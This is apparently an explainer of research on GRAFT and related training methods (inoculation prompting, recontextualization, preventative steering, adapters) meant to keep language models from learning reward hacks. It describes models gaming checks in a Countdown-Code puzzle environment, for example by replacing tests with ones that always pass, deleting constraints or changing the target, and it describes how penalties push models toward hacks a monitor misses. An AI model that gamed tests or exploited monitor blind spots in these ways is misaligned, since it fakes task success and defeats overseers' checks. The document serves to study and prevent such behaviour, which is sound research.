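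The other idea behind GRAFT starts from the fact that a model learns little from an example it already predicts well. Suppose a model is learning to imitate a recorded text and gives the next word a probability of $p$. Under the standard training loss, the push on that word's score is proportional to

$$1 - p$$

If the model gives the next word of a hack a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. If something temporary, such as an instruction to cheat, raises the probability to 0.9, the push falls to 0.1. The permanent parameters then change much less, and the developers can remove the temporary influence after training.

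The methods below differ mainly in what they use as the temporary influence. In each method, the influence must make the unwanted behavior more likely without doing the same for the intended behavior, because otherwise the model would learn less of both.

### Inoculation prompting

The simplest temporary influence is a sentence in the prompt. Two teams developed this method independently and published it in October 2025, both calling it inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the expected answer. They added an instruction requesting such code to each training prompt, then left it out during testing. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than it had before training, even though the training data contained no honest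 solutions. The researchers think it learned to follow instructions and write proper code without adopting the cheating.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed in *Inoculation Prompting* how selective the effect can be. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the prompts of the Spanish training examples, the trained model never answered in Spanish without that instruction and reliably used French instead.

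Tan and colleagues explain this in terms of surprise, much like the calculation above, and tested the explanation with invented associations. They first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. When they then tried to stop the model from learning Spanish, telling it "You are Bob" worked about as well as explicitly instructing it to speak Spanish. The same method worked less well with Alice, who wrote in capital letters.

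The method has also worked in reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Anthropic experiments by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, the method reduced the broader misbehavior that followed from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. That figure measures how far the misbehavior spread to other situations, not how often the model hacked. *Steering RL Training* measured hacking itself and found only partial protection.

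Developers have to know about a behavior before they can ask for it, so an inoculation prompt is a poor defense against a loophole nobody has found. The model also has to respond to the request. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that elicited more of the behavior before training usually protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. But the effect of wording could be hard to predict. In a test of flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

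The model may also show the unwanted behavior under other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. These models still misbehaved under various other system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), including a benign one. Tan and colleagues had seen similar effects in their own models. A model that rarely misbehaves under the standard prompt may therefore have learned the behavior but show it mainly in particular contexts.

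### Recontextualization

Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because the model writes its own training examples. If the prompt tells it to cheat, it cheats more often while exploring, which gives training more cheating to reinforce. In recontextualization, which Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model makes its attempts under the ordinary prompt. As Ward and colleagues describe it, the developers then insert the instruction to misbehave only for the parameter update and leave it out when they release the model.

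If a model rewrites the tests under a normal prompt and earns a high reward, the update treats the attempt as a response to a prompt that asked for cheating, so the model mainly learns to cheat on request. According to Tan and colleagues, the method can be effective against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, but it depends on a prompt that elicits the behavior. It also updates the model as though it had written each attempt in response to a different prompt, and reinforcement learning often becomes less stable when the training data doesn't match what the model would currently write.

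### Preventative steering

A developer can also produce the behavior without words, by changing the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. Preventative steering, from work by Runjin Chen and colleagues in 2025, begins with a vector that represents the unwanted trait:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

The two terms are the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it does not. During training, the developers add a multiple of $v$ to the activations at each step, which pushes the model toward the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then no longer needs to shift in that direction itself to fit the data. The developers stop adding the vector when training ends.

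Because the vector acts inside the network, preventative steering can sometimes work where a prompt fails. Riché and colleagues tested three cases in which prompts could not elicit the unwanted trait: hate speech from a model trained to refuse it, flattery from a model that did not reliably follow instructions, and a cipher the model had not yet learned. Preventative steering worked well in two of the three, while inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. The main limitation of preventative steering is that it represents the trait as a single direction, usually at a fixed strength, which may be too crude for a behavior that takes several forms or requires a new skill.

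### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues proposed using an adapter as the temporary influence. They first train an inoculation adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They freeze it, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on the real task data, which contains both wanted and unwanted traits. They then discard the inoculation adapter and keep the task adapter.

In one experiment, the task data was advice recommending dangerous extreme sports, translated into French. The researchers wanted the model to learn French without becoming broadly misaligned, which training on bad advice can cause. They trained the inoculation adapter on about 5,000 ordinary conversations whose answers another model had rewritten to be egregiously misaligned. The finished model was less misaligned than one trained with inoculation prompting, and it spoke French about as often. The adapter's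 examples came from a different source than the task data, so the protection did not require showing the model the same bad advice beforehand.

The cipher experiment most clearly shows an adapter doing something a prompt could not. The training answers were in French, with each letter shifted according to its position in the word. The researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher, which it could not write on request. With ordinary training, the quality of its encoded French rose from close to 0 with 5,000 examples to above 0.20 with 50,000. With an inoculation adapter, it learned French without reliably learning the cipher.

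Across nine experiments and five model families, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but retained less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. Variants that adjusted the adapter's strength from word to word retained more but suppressed less. The confidence intervals were wide, so it is unclear how much better any of these versions is than the earlier methods. Far fewer prompts could bring back the unwanted behavior with the basic version than with inoculation prompting.

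Unlike prompting, the method requires developers to collect or create examples of the bad behavior before the main training begins. This is feasible for flattery or hate speech, but much harder for hacks that first appear later, while the model is training on a new task.

### What GRAFT takes from each

GRAFT avoids that preparation by letting the adapter learn the bad behavior during the main training. Ward and colleagues add two adapters to a frozen pretrained model, the RETAIN adapter for the intended behavior and the FORGET adapter for the hacking. Gradient routing uses the monitor's flags as labels, so a flagged trajectory updates only the FORGET adapter, while an unflagged one updates both. Deleting the FORGET adapter at the end completes the expand-route-ablate sequence that Cloud and colleagues used.

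Ward and colleagues describe the FORGET adapter as an inoculation adapter that the model learns as it trains. Its examples are the model's own detected hacks, so developers don't have to write a prompt that elicits them or assemble a dataset beforehand. They do need a monitor that catches at least some of the hacking. The protection also has to build up, because a new FORGET adapter contains no hacking behavior and cannot make the first hacks less surprising.

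GRAFT is closer to inoculation prompting than to recontextualization in that the FORGET adapter is on both while the model makes its attempts and while it is updated on them. The model may therefore hack often throughout training. GRAFT allows this because its success is measured by what remains after the adapter is deleted.

Ward and colleagues also borrow a precaution from earlier work on gradient routing, which is to train the model partly in the form they intend to keep. Shilov and colleagues did this by switching off the removable parameters on harmless text, and Roland and colleagues did it by training on most general text without any module. GRAFT does it through extra training steps, called anchor updates, with only the RETAIN adapter on.

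GRAFT's setting also differs from that of the earlier studies, which mostly dealt with labels missing at random, not with blind spots. Ward and colleagues apply the method to much larger models, of up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning, compared with 273,000 in the gridworld.

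## How GRAFT works, step by step

Ward and colleagues add the RETAIN and FORGET adapters before training and delete the FORGET adapter afterward. During training, the software repeats the same short procedure at every step.

### Where the adapters go

A language model is a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, the 8-billion-parameter Alibaba model in the largest of the reinforcement learning experiments, has 36. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a block of artificial neurons that processes the information at each position in the text. GRAFT adds both adapters alongside this block in every layer. The original MLP and the two adapters receive the same input, and the model adds up their outputs:

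$$\text{output} = \text{MLP}(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents one position in the text at that layer (4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B). $\text{MLP}(x)$ is the output of the frozen original block, $g_R(x)$ is the output of the RETAIN adapter, and $g_F(x)$ is the output of the FORGET adapter. Deleting the FORGET adapter removes the last term and leaves the other two unchanged.

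Each adapter is a miniature version of the block it sits beside:

$$g(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each turn $x$ into a list of $n$ numbers, where $n$ is the number of neurons the adapter adds to the layer. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The symbol $\odot$ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry, so the gate list controls how much of the other list gets through. $W_{\text{down}}$ then turns the result into a list as long as $x$. Ward and colleagues set $W_{\text{down}}$ to zero at the start, so the adapters have no effect until training changes them.

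Each of the three matrices holds $d \times n$ numbers, where $d$ is the length of $x$. With $L$ layers, an adapter has $3dnL$ parameters. For Qwen3-8B this is

$$3 \times 4{,}096 \times 64 \times 36 \approx 28.3 \text{ million}$$

| Model | Layers | Neurons per adapter in each layer | Parameters per adapter | Both adapters, relative to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 30 | 16 | 0.83 million | 1.2% |
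| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 64 | 28.3 million | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 64 | 62.9 million | 0.4% |

### Why not LoRA

The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), adds the product of two much thinner matrices to one of the model's existing matrices $W$, without adding any neurons. Ward and colleagues tried it for GRAFT and found that it separated hacking from the intended behavior less well than the parallel MLP branches did.

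They think the reason is that two LoRA adapters on the same matrix simply add together. In the extreme case, each adapter could be any matrix at all, and the model would use

$$W + \Delta_R + \Delta_F$$

The loss then depends only on the sum of the two adapters, so its gradient is identical for both:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_R} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_F}$$

Every unflagged attempt would therefore change the two adapters in the same way, so the FORGET adapter could not receive more than half of the update from an undetected hack, however much hacking behavior it had already learned. Real LoRA adapters are more restricted, but Ward and colleagues expect a weaker version of the effect to build up over training and the two adapters to end up learning similar things.

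Parallel branches avoid the problem because each has its own neurons. If a neuron in the FORGET adapter is already active on hacks, an undetected hack can strengthen that neuron without having the same effect in the RETAIN adapter. This explanation is plausible, but Ward and colleagues offer it only as their best guess about the LoRA result and did not test it.

### One training step

Each step uses two environments (sets of tasks with a program that scores them). The target environment has the tasks the developers want the model to learn, and its reward has a loophole. The anchor environment has related tasks, ideally with no loophole. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, a step goes as follows:

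1. The model makes 1,024 attempts in the target environment with both adapters on, 16 for each of 64 prompts.
2. The model makes 64 attempts in the anchor environment with only the RETAIN adapter on.
3. The environments score the attempts, and the monitor flags the target attempts in which it detects a hack. The flags do not change any scores.
4. The training software calculates an advantage for every attempt.
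5. The RETAIN adapter learns from the unflagged target attempts and the anchor attempts.
6. The FORGET adapter learns from all the target attempts, with double weight on the flagged ones.

Ward and colleagues also trained the 135-million-parameter model SmolLM2 in six small environments. In one of them, the model answers simple questions and earns 1 point for a correct answer. On questions about color, it can earn another 0.1 points by adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor flags the first three words but never "indeed".

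Suppose the model answers the question "What color is a banana?" four times. It writes that a banana is actually yellow (1.1 points, flagged), indeed yellow (1.1 points, unflagged), yellow (1 point) and green (0 points).

### Scoring the attempts

Ward and colleagues make one change to the GRPO advantage, which is to leave flagged attempts out of the mean:

$$\hat{a}_\tau = \frac{r_\tau - \text{mean of the unflagged rewards in the group}}{\text{standard deviation of all rewards in the group} + \epsilon}$$

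Here $\tau$ is an attempt, $r_\tau$ is its reward and $\hat{a}_\tau$ is its advantage. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the monitor flags every attempt in the group, the mean includes all of them.

In the example, the unflagged rewards are 1.1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.7. The standard deviation of all four rewards is about 0.46. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from plain GRPO and from GRPO with a 2-point penalty on the flagged answer.

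| Answer | Reward | Plain GRPO | Penalty of 2 | GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "actually yellow" (flagged hack) | 1.1 | +0.65 | −1.47 | +0.86 |
| "indeed yellow" (undetected hack) | 1.1 | +0.65 | +0.98 | +0.86 |
| "yellow" (honest) | 1.0 | +0.43 | +0.86 | +0.65 |
| "green" (wrong) | 0 | −1.73 | −0.37 | −1.51 |

With the penalty, the undetected hack, "indeed", has a higher advantage than any other answer, so training favors it. GRAFT gives the two hacks equal advantages, so a model with both adapters on gains nothing by switching from "actually" to "indeed".

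These figures use the population standard deviation, as do Bay and Yearick (2026) in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size. That would shrink every advantage in the table by 13% and leave the order unchanged.

### Why flagged attempts are left out of the mean

In plain GRPO, the advantages in a group add up to zero. But the RETAIN adapter doesn't learn from flagged attempts, which usually have high rewards. With the ordinary mean, the three answers in the example that update the RETAIN adapter would have advantages of +0.65, +0.43 and −1.73. These add up to −0.65, while GRAFT's values add up to zero.

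For example, suppose a group has one flagged hack that earns 1.1 points and three honest, correct answers that earn 1 point each. Plain GRPO gives the hack an advantage of +1.73 and each correct answer an advantage of −0.58. Since the RETAIN adapter doesn't train on the hack, this group would only train it away from the correct answers. With GRAFT's mean, each correct answer gets an advantage of zero, so the group doesn't change the RETAIN adapter. Ward and colleagues found that advantages with a negative average made the model less stable when run with only the RETAIN adapter on.

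A short calculation shows what else the ordinary mean would do. Let $b$ be the number subtracted from each reward, $p$ the probability that an attempt goes unflagged and $\bar{r}$ the average reward of unflagged attempts. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the average push that the target attempts give the RETAIN adapter is

$$p\,\nabla \bar{r} + (\bar{r} - b)\,\nabla p$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the change in the RETAIN adapter's parameters that would increase a quantity fastest. The term with $\nabla \bar{r}$ improves the reward of unflagged attempts, and the term with $\nabla p$ changes how often attempts go unflagged. If $b$ is the ordinary mean, hacks usually raise it above $\bar{r}$, so $\bar{r} - b$ is negative. Training would then push the RETAIN adapter toward flagged hacks, even though the adapter never learns directly from them. A value of $b$ below $\bar{r}$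 would push the adapter away from flagged hacks, much as a penalty does. GRAFT sets $b$ close to $\bar{r}$, so the adapter gets almost no push in either direction.

Ward and colleagues say that their change does not affect which policy the model learns on average. They rely on a standard result, which Bay and Yearick also state, that subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average update unchanged because the effects cancel over all the attempts the model might make. This holds for the two adapters together, since flagged and unflagged attempts have the same total weight, but not for the RETAIN adapter alone, because that adapter skips some attempts.

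The result is also only approximate in small groups, because GRAFT compares each unflagged attempt with a mean that includes the attempt's own reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, compares this to grading a student on a curve that includes the student's own score. Comparing each attempt only with the others would remove the problem, though according to the guide the practical difference should be modest in groups of reasonable size.

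In GRAFT, however, the number that matters is how many attempts in the group are unflagged. If there are $k$ of them, including an attempt's own reward in the mean multiplies its advantage by

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

Flagged attempts are not part of the mean, so their advantages do not shrink. With 10 unflagged attempts in a group of 16, the factor is 0.9 and has little effect. With two it is 0.5, and with one it is zero. So if the model hacks detectably in 15 of 16 attempts and solves the problem honestly in the last, it learns nothing from the honest solution.

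### The two gradients

Once it has the advantages, the training software calculates a loss for each attempt. GRAFT uses GRPO's standard loss. GRPO is itself a variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it partly to save memory. For an attempt of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\ell(\pi, \tau, \hat{a}) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\,\hat{a},\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{lo}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{hi}})\,\hat{a}\big) - \beta D_t\Big]$$

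Here $\pi$ is the model in whichever configuration made the attempt. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability the model now gives to token $t$, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the software splits each step's attempts into four batches and updates the adapters after each one, so the model has changed by the later batches. The clip function limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28. Together with the minimum, it stops a token from pushing the model further once the token's ratio has passed the limit in the direction the advantage favors.

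The last term discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point. $D_t$ estimates how different its predictions are from those of the model without adapters, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. Ward and colleagues used 0.05 for the smallest model and 0 for Qwen3-8B.

What matters for GRAFT is that, with the advantages fixed, the total loss is a sum with a separate term for each attempt. The software can therefore give each term a different weight for each adapter. Let $\ell(\pi, S)$ be the sum of the losses over a set of attempts $S$. The two gradients are

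$$g_R = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_{\theta_R}\big[\ell(\pi_{R+F}, B_U) + 0 \cdot \ell(\pi_{R+F}, B_F) + \ell(\pi_R, B_A)\big]$$

$$g_F = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_{\theta_F}\big[\ell(\pi_{R+F}, B_U) + 2 \cdot \ell(\pi_{R+F}, B_F)\big]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\theta_R$ and $\theta_F$ are the parameters of the RETAIN and FORGET adapters, and $\nabla_{\theta_R}$ and $\nabla_{\theta_F}$ are gradients with respect to those parameters.
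- $\pi_{R+F}$ is the model with both adapters on, and $\pi_R$ is the model with only the RETAIN adapter on.
- $B_U$ is the set of unflagged target attempts, $B_F$ the set of flagged target attempts and $B_A$ the set of anchor attempts.
- $N$ is the total number of target and anchor attempts.

In the banana example, the weighted advantages for the RETAIN adapter are 0 for "actually yellow", +0.86 for "indeed yellow", +0.65 for "yellow" and −1.51 for "green". The FORGET adapter has the same values except for "actually yellow", which gets about +1.73, twice 0.86.

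### Why flagged attempts count double

The weight of 2 keeps routing from acting as a penalty. An unflagged hack changes two adapters, both in ways that make the hack more likely, while a flagged hack changes only one. Without this weight, training would reinforce detectable hacks more slowly than undetectable ones, which would push the model toward hacks the monitor misses.

For a single attempt, let $s_R$ and $s_F$ be the gradients of its log-probability with respect to the two adapters, and let $w_R$ and $w_F$ be the weights on the attempt in each adapter's update. After a small ordinary gradient step of size $\eta$, the log-probability of the attempt rises by about

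$$\eta\,\hat{a}\,\big(w_R\,|s_R|^2 + w_F\,|s_F|^2\big)$$

Both weights are 1 for an unflagged attempt, while for a flagged attempt $w_R$ is 0 and $w_F$ is 2. If the two gradients are the same size, the result equals $2\eta\,\hat{a}\,|s_F|^2$ in both cases.

Ward and colleagues use adapters with the same number of parameters and initialize them in the same way, so the gradients should be about the same size on average at first. Their sizes may differ once the adapters have learned different things, and then the doubling is only an approximate correction. Ward and colleagues expect GRAFT to work with adapters of different sizes too, but they have not tested this.

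### Why the optimizer also needs a change

The software doesn't apply the gradients directly. It passes them to Adam, a widely used optimizer that adjusts the size of each parameter's step. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and takes a step proportional to $m/\sqrt{v}$. Kingma and Ba point out in *Adam* (2014) that multiplying all the gradients by a constant $c$ therefore makes no difference:

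$$\frac{c\,m}{\sqrt{c^2\,v}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

This is normally an advantage, but it would interfere with GRAFT's weights. If the monitor flagged every target attempt, the weights would double all the FORGET adapter's gradients, and Adam would cancel the doubling completely. The zero weight on flagged attempts makes the RETAIN adapter's gradient smaller, and Adam would compensate by taking larger steps on the remaining attempts.

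Ward and colleagues solve this by calculating the two averages from different gradients. For each adapter $X$ (RETAIN or FORGET), the average gradient becomes

$$m_X^{\text{new}} = \beta_1\,m_X^{\text{old}} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_X$$

and the average squared gradient becomes

$$v_X^{\text{new}} = \beta_2\,v_X^{\text{old}} + (1-\beta_2)\,\bar{g}_X^{\,2}$$

$\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change. The gradient $g_X$ comes from the formulas above, with weights of 0 and 2. The gradient $\bar{g}_X$ is what the adapter would have had without routing, with both weights set to 1 and averaged over only the attempts made with that adapter on. The weights now affect $m$ but not $v$, so they no longer cancel.

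Flagged hacks therefore still slightly influence the RETAIN adapter. Their gradients enter $v_R$, which affects how far each parameter moves, but not $m_R$, which determines whether the parameter increases or decreases.

### Anchor updates

During target attempts, the RETAIN adapter always works alongside the FORGET adapter. Both alter the information that every later layer receives, and training adjusts the RETAIN adapter to suit that combination. Deleting the FORGET adapter changes the input to nearly every layer, so the RETAIN adapter could produce poor text even if it has learned what it should. Similarly, the ablated story model of Cloud and colleagues needed repair before it wrote coherently.

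Anchor updates address this during training. They are the only part of the training procedure that directly improves the deployment configuration's output. Their importance varies between the experiments.

The algorithm does not route anchor attempts, so when the model hacks in the anchor environment, the RETAIN adapter learns from the hack even if the monitor would have flagged it. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because a successful hack makes hacking more likely in later anchor attempts. Ward and colleagues therefore want an anchor environment that has no loopholes but is similar enough to the target environment for practice there to be useful. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, they used ordinary programming problems.

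The paper acknowledges that developers may find it hard to obtain a hack-free environment. As one option, it suggests easier versions of the task, where developers may be able to verify that no hacks exist. The experiments in the six small environments instead used the target environment itself as the anchor and subtracted 2 points from flagged anchor attempts.

This second approach brings back the reward penalty and some of its risk. That risk is limited because each step has only 128 anchor attempts, compared with 512 target attempts. Without the target attempts, this version would be ordinary GRPO with a penalty, so developers can adjust the mix to choose how much to rely on each method.

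### Training on recorded attempts

GRAFT can also train a model to imitate a fixed set of recordings. It then uses the ordinary next-word prediction loss and needs no advantages. Recordings labeled as hacks update only the FORGET adapter, at double weight. A random 1% of the other recordings serve as anchors, and the rest update both adapters.

### What it costs

Updating on one attempt takes about as much compute with GRAFT as with normal adapter training, given the same number of adapter parameters. A simple implementation is slower because it runs flagged, unflagged and anchor attempts through the model separately. For the smallest model, Ward and colleagues wrote custom code that processes them in parallel. They expect the overhead to nearly disappear for large models, since hardware can only process a few attempts at a time with models that size.

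The anchor attempts are extra work, equal to about 6% of the target attempts in the Qwen3-8B experiment and 25% in the small environments. The FORGET adapter also adds some computation, but the adapter is tiny compared with the model. A Qwen3-8B run took two to four hours on one Nvidia H200 data-center processor. Training Qwen3-32B on recordings took four hours on eight H200s.

With GRAFT, the reward usually leveled off after about as many updates as in normal training. But in some of the small environments, hacking in the deployment configuration fell only after that point, so Ward and colleagues trained for longer. A developer who stopped as soon as the reward leveled off might release a model that still hacks.

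The finished model takes almost no extra compute to run. For Qwen3-32B, Ward and colleagues merged the adapters into the original MLPs and set the FORGET adapter's $W_{\text{down}}$ to zero. The result is a standard Qwen3 model with slightly wider layers, which ordinary software can run.

### What the RETAIN adapter still learns from undetected hacks

The algorithm does not stop undetected hacks from updating the RETAIN adapter. In the banana example, the undetected hack "indeed yellow" updates both adapters and has an advantage of +0.86, compared with +0.65 for the honest answer. The RETAIN adapter therefore gets a stronger push toward the hack than toward the honest answer.

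Data filtering would give almost the same advantages. Dropping "actually yellow" and applying plain GRPO to the other three answers gives +0.81 for "indeed yellow", +0.60 for "yellow" and −1.41 for "green". These values are GRAFT's advantages for the RETAIN adapter divided by 1.07. Judged by this one set of advantages, GRAFT protects the deployed model no better than filtering, which lets the model keep learning undetectable hacks.

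Apart from the anchor updates, the difference between the two methods is that GRAFT keeps the FORGET adapter on during both the attempts and the updates. GRAFT can therefore remove hacks that the monitor never flags only if the FORGET adapter makes those hacks rarer during training or reduces how much the RETAIN adapter learns from each one.

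## An 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles

In their largest reinforcement learning experiment, Ward and colleagues tested the FORGET adapter by training Qwen3-8B on number puzzles that it could either solve or cheat on in three ways. A monitor detected only one of these ways of cheating. The researchers compared GRAFT with a reward penalty, with two methods that supply the bad behavior and then withdraw it, and with partial versions of GRAFT.

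### The puzzle and its two files

The puzzles come from *Countdown-Code*, the environment in which Khalifa and colleagues had kept hacking below 20% with a penalty. Each puzzle gives the model a few whole numbers and a target, and the model has to write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target using every number exactly once. For the numbers 44, 19 and 35 and the target 98, one answer is 44 + 19 + 35.

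The model receives the puzzle as two short Python files. The solution file lists the numbers and the target, with a blank for the expression. The test file contains a function that checks whether the expression uses the right numbers, contains only arithmetic, and equals the target. The model must return edited versions of both files.

The environment then runs the returned test on the returned solution and gives full reward if the test passes. The model can edit both the test and the puzzle. The researchers keep an untouched copy of the test, which they use only for measurement. An attempt counts as a hack if it passes the model's version of the test without solving the original puzzle.

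This makes hacking easy to measure exactly, which is why Khalifa and colleagues built the environment. Ordinary mathematics training leaves little to exploit, because the program only compares the model's answer with the right one. Realistic coding environments have many loopholes, but checking whether the model did the job takes a lot of work and often requires judgment.

### Three ways to cheat

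One puzzle in *Countdown-Code* has the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57. It has an honest solution, 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10, but two of the trained models failed to find one and cheated. All the puzzles in the main GRAFT experiment allow the same three kinds of hack:

- **Trivial test substitution.** The model replaces the test with one that always passes. A 7-billion-parameter model did this on the puzzle above, after writing in its reasoning that an exhaustive search had found no solution.
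- **Constraint removal.** The model deletes the check on which numbers the expression uses. With that check gone, even the expression "57" would pass.
- **Problem substitution.** The model changes the numbers or the target and solves the easier puzzle. A 3-billion-parameter model changed the target from 57 to 175 and answered 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

Ward and colleagues used a monitor that flags every trivial test and nothing else. In the earlier formula for the gain from hacking, $m$ is 0 for trivial tests and 1 for the other two hacks, so no penalty can make constraint removal unprofitable.

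This blind spot is deliberate. The file comparison behind the successful penalty in *Countdown-Code* would catch all three hacks. The GRAFT experiment therefore models situations where developers have no such check, and it provides little evidence about how to train on these particular puzzles.

### Teaching the model to cheat first

Qwen3-8B does not normally learn to cheat on these puzzles. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat, and Qwen3-8B was among those that got better at arithmetic instead.

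Qwen3-8B did learn to hack during reinforcement learning when the researchers first primed it by training it to imitate 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% were hacks because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it was stuck. After this priming, Qwen3-8B's hacking rate peaked at between 80% and 90%.

Ward and colleagues primed Qwen3-8B with the same code and data, and started every method from the primed model. This model hacked in 4.7% of attempts. Trivial tests made up 2.0 percentage points, constraint removal 1.6, problem substitution 0.8 and other hacks 0.4, which add up to 4.8 because of rounding.

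At that rate, the 1,024 attempts in the first training step would contain about 20 trivial tests and 16 constraint removals. A penalized model was therefore already using an undetectable hack often enough for training to reinforce it, and did not have to invent one.

Priming makes the experiment more reliable but somewhat less natural. The contamination is still realistic, because developers often train models on another model's successful outputs, and nobody planted the hacks in this data. Khalifa and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy with another model, Qwen2.5-7B. They removed the hacks from its priming data, and hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model's true solve rate reached about 78%, higher than with any other countermeasure they tried. But they needed the exact checker to find those hacks, and a monitor that misses some kinds of hacks would have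 left some of them in.

### What each method produced

Ward and colleagues ran GRAFT eight times and each baseline three times, for 200 steps per run. They measured hacking on the ordinary puzzles. They measured arithmetic separately in a clean environment with the same kind of puzzle but without the two files, so hacking was impossible.

With no intervention, the model learned to write trivial tests in most attempts. Two of the three runs collapsed, and the solve rate in the clean environment fell far below the primed model's as hacking replaced arithmetic. *Countdown-Code* similarly reports that primed Qwen3-8B's true solve rate dropped as hacking rose sharply.

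The reward penalty eliminated trivial tests, but constraint removal rose from 1.6% to about 26% of attempts. Ward and colleagues got similar results with penalties of different sizes.

Inoculation prompting (asking the model to hack, but only during training) and preventative steering both reduced hacking without eliminating it. For preventative steering, the researchers added the steering vector at the layer where it caused the most hacking. Both methods left the model worse at the puzzles than GRAFT did.

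Another baseline model trained only in GRAFT's anchor environment, a set of medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. It did not learn to hack, but it got only slightly better at the puzzles, so LeetCode practice does not explain GRAFT's gains.

In GRAFT without routing, the model had the same two adapters, but every attempt updated both, whether or not the monitor flagged it. The researchers still deleted the FORGET adapter at the end. The resulting model solved as many puzzles as the GRAFT model but hacked in roughly 22% of attempts.

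The GRAFT models wrote trivial tests in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. With the FORGET adapter deleted, they used hacks of any kind in 1.6% of attempts, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points over the eight runs. That is about a third of the primed model's hacking rate before any reinforcement learning.

The comparison with the unrouted version is the most informative because both versions used the same learning rate (the overall size of the updates), so the difference between 22% and 1.6% can be attributed to routing. Some other part of the setup must also have reduced hacking, because even the unrouted version hacked much less than the model trained with no intervention. Deleting an adapter, the anchor updates and a lower learning rate could all have contributed.

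### What the monitor happened to catch

Constraint removal and problem substitution never became more common while GRAFT was running. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model was already earning full reward with trivial tests and so gained little from other hacks. In this experiment, GRAFT therefore avoided teaching undetectable hacks but did not have to solve the harder problem of removing ones the model had already learned during training.

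The monitor also happened to detect the hack that the primed model preferred. Results in *Countdown-Code* suggest that the priming data largely determines this preference. After priming and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test in nearly all of its hacks. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack without priming, always changed the target instead.

If the monitor had caught only constraint removal, it would have missed the model's preferred hack. Examples of that hack would have updated both adapters from the first step, and the FORGET adapter would have had few flagged examples to learn from. Ward and colleagues do not report this version of the experiment. The good result therefore applies to a monitor that catches the most common form of cheating and misses rarer ones. Many real monitors may well be like this, since developers are most likely to notice common hacks, but a new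 loophole could be both common and unnoticed.

### Two figures for the gain in arithmetic

The paper gives two different figures for how much GRAFT improved the model at the puzzles. According to the main text, the solve rate in the clean environment rose by roughly 16 percentage points on average. An appendix table lists task performance as 79.2% for GRAFT and 60.2% for the primed model, a difference of 19 points.

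Ward and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The two figures may come from different tests, since the table does not specify which version of the puzzles it refers to, but this is a guess. The conclusion is the same with either figure, because the gain is large compared with the table's standard error of 1.0 point. In the main text, Ward and colleagues describe GRAFT's solve rate as on par with the best baselines, so its advantage in this experiment is that the model hacks less.

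### How fair the comparisons are

Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for most methods, choosing the values that looked best on the two measures a developer could see, the reward and the rate of flagged hacks. They used 0.000167 for GRAFT and 0.0005 for two baselines, the penalty and preventative steering.

Tuning the penalty this way can favor a learning rate at which the model learns more undetectable hacking, because an undetected constraint removal raises the reward without adding flags and so counts as a success. The choice is defensible, since a real developer would face the same problem and could not see the undetected hacking either. But the 26% figure comes from a penalty tuned with the monitor's blind spot in place, and a different learning rate might have produced less hacking.

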